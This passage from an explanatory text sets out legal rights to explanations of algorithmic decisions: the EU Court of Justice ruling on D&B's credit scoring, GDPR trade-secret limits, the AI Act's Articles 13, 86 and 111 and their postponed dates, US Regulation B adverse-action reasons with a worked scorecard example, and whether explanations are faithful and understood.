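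The Court required D&B to explain the procedure it had "actually applied", and held that CK could ask why the actual result differed from the one D&B had given her. It did not say that she must receive enough information to check D&B's explanation herself. The Court pointed out that Article 15 separately entitles her to see her personal data and check that they are correct, but correct data do not prove that D&B used them in the way it described.

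### Trade secrets

D&B had also relied on trade secrecy, which is a different obstacle from a model being too complicated to understand. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that a member state cannot decide in advance, by a general rule, whether secrecy outweighs access. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

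Officials may therefore see much more of a model than the applicant does. Article 58 of the GDPR also lets data protection authorities demand any information they need for their work. An authority that had a lender's full rule could answer the auditor's earlier question about old defaults.

### Decision and procedure in the ruling

The judgment contains requirements of both kinds:

| What the company must explain | What it concerns |
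|---|---|
| how the mechanism functions | the procedure |
| the result | the decision |
| which of the person's data it used | the decision |
| how different data would have changed the result (one acceptable way to explain) | the decision |
| the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach a specific result | both |

In its formal answer to the Vienna court (last row), the Court requires an explanation of the procedure, but only as the company applied it to one person's data. CK has no right to an account of how D&B scores everyone in Austria. This fits the weak dependence claim, that understanding a decision takes some general knowledge of the model. The Court read the GDPR more broadly than Wachter and colleagues did, because it included the result in the right to an explanation. It agreed with them that the right has limits, and cited official guidelines that do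 not necessarily require a company to disclose its full algorithm.

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and the European Parliament was still considering them as of August 2026, according to the lawyer Jade Kowalski (2026) in *AI Act*.

### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act has separate articles on the transparency of systems and the explanation of decisions. Both apply to high-risk systems, which include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

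*Article 13* requires developers to make the operation of a high-risk system transparent enough for *deployers*, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply clear and correct instructions. This helps the bank that bought the scoring software understand what a score means and when to distrust it, but gives the loan applicant nothing directly. The article requires general information about a system, partly so that deployers can understand individual outputs.

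The current text of *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the systems in Annex III. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

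This right can apply even if a human makes the final decision. Suppose a loan officer weighs a model's score against two payslips and a reference, then refuses the application. Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover the decision because it is not fully automated, but Article 86 would entitle the applicant to know what part the score played. It is unclear from the text of Article 86 whether the bank would also have to explain how the model arrived at the score. The bank might tell her, "We refused you mainly because your score was below our minimum." That answer describes the system's role and a main element of the decision, but it does not explain the score.

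Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. According to an essay published by the research programme AlgoSoc, its practical effect may be limited because the GDPR right takes precedence where the two overlap, and because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems.

The two articles now have different starting dates. Article 13 was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed this to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. They cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Article 86 is in a chapter that they did not postpone, so it falls under the Act's general starting date, which Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives as 2 August 2026.

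Even so, a refused applicant may not be able to use Article 86 in December 2026. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, among other rules. One could argue that credit scoring doesn't need the classification rules, because Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which lists it.

Article 111 of the Act is a bigger obstacle. As amended, it exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new starting date, unless the design of those systems changes significantly after that date. The Act counts deployers as operators. Read literally, this would exempt lenders from Article 86 for every scoring model they use today, until the model's design changes significantly. It may be hard to say whether a lender that refits its model every year has made such a change. Systems intended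 for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

If Article 86 already applies, deployers owe applicants explanations now, but Article 13 does not require the developers of their systems to make the outputs interpretable until December 2027.

### Credit refusals in the United States

The American duty is older and narrower. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender may not simply say that she failed to reach the required score.

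The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must be factors the scoring system actually scored. A lender may not leave out a principal reason just because its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant would then know which factor mattered but not what would have changed the decision. The Court of Justice suggested giving CK this second kind of information.

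The commentary accepts two ways of choosing the principal reasons from a points-based scorecard. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. It then names the factors on which she fell furthest short. The two methods can give different answers, as in this invented example:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
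|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 20 | 18 |
| Savings | 0 | 6 | 12 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 15 points short on residence, 6 on savings and 5 on income. Compared with all applicants, she is 20 points short on income, 13 on residence and 12 on savings. If the lender names two reasons, it would give residence and savings under the first method but income and residence under the second, even though the decision and the fully readable scorecard are the same.

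For a scorecard that adds up points, the gap in the second method is the factor's Shapley value with its sign reversed. Regulators therefore accepted a simple method related to SHAP long before SHAP existed. A neural network does not give separate points for each factor, so a lender that uses one needs another way to find the principal reasons. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, stated in guidance that a lender cannot avoid the duty to give reasons by arguing that its model is too complex to explain. The Bureau can withdraw its guidance, but only Congress can repeal the duty, because it is in the statute.

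### Checking whether an explanation is true and understood

These rules show what institutions expect from an explanation. The GDPR right is meant to help people contest decisions, Article 13 to help organisations use systems properly, and the American notice gives a refused borrower the main reasons. Whether a particular explanation is faithful to the model is a separate factual question. D&B must describe the procedure it actually applied, and an American lender must name factors it actually scored, but neither the judgment nor Regulation B sets a minimum score for faithfulness.

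Unusually, CK could see a problem with the information D&B sent her, because it contradicted the refusal. If D&B had sent an equally inaccurate explanation that matched the refusal, she would have had little reason to doubt it. A data protection authority with access to the model could check such an explanation by rerunning the assessment with changed data.

The legal requirement that explanations be intelligible also does not show that people understand them. The Court of Justice interpreted the requirement without having to test an explanation on anyone. A regulator would have to test applicants to find out whether they understand an explanation, as researchers have tested people's understanding of models and surrogates.
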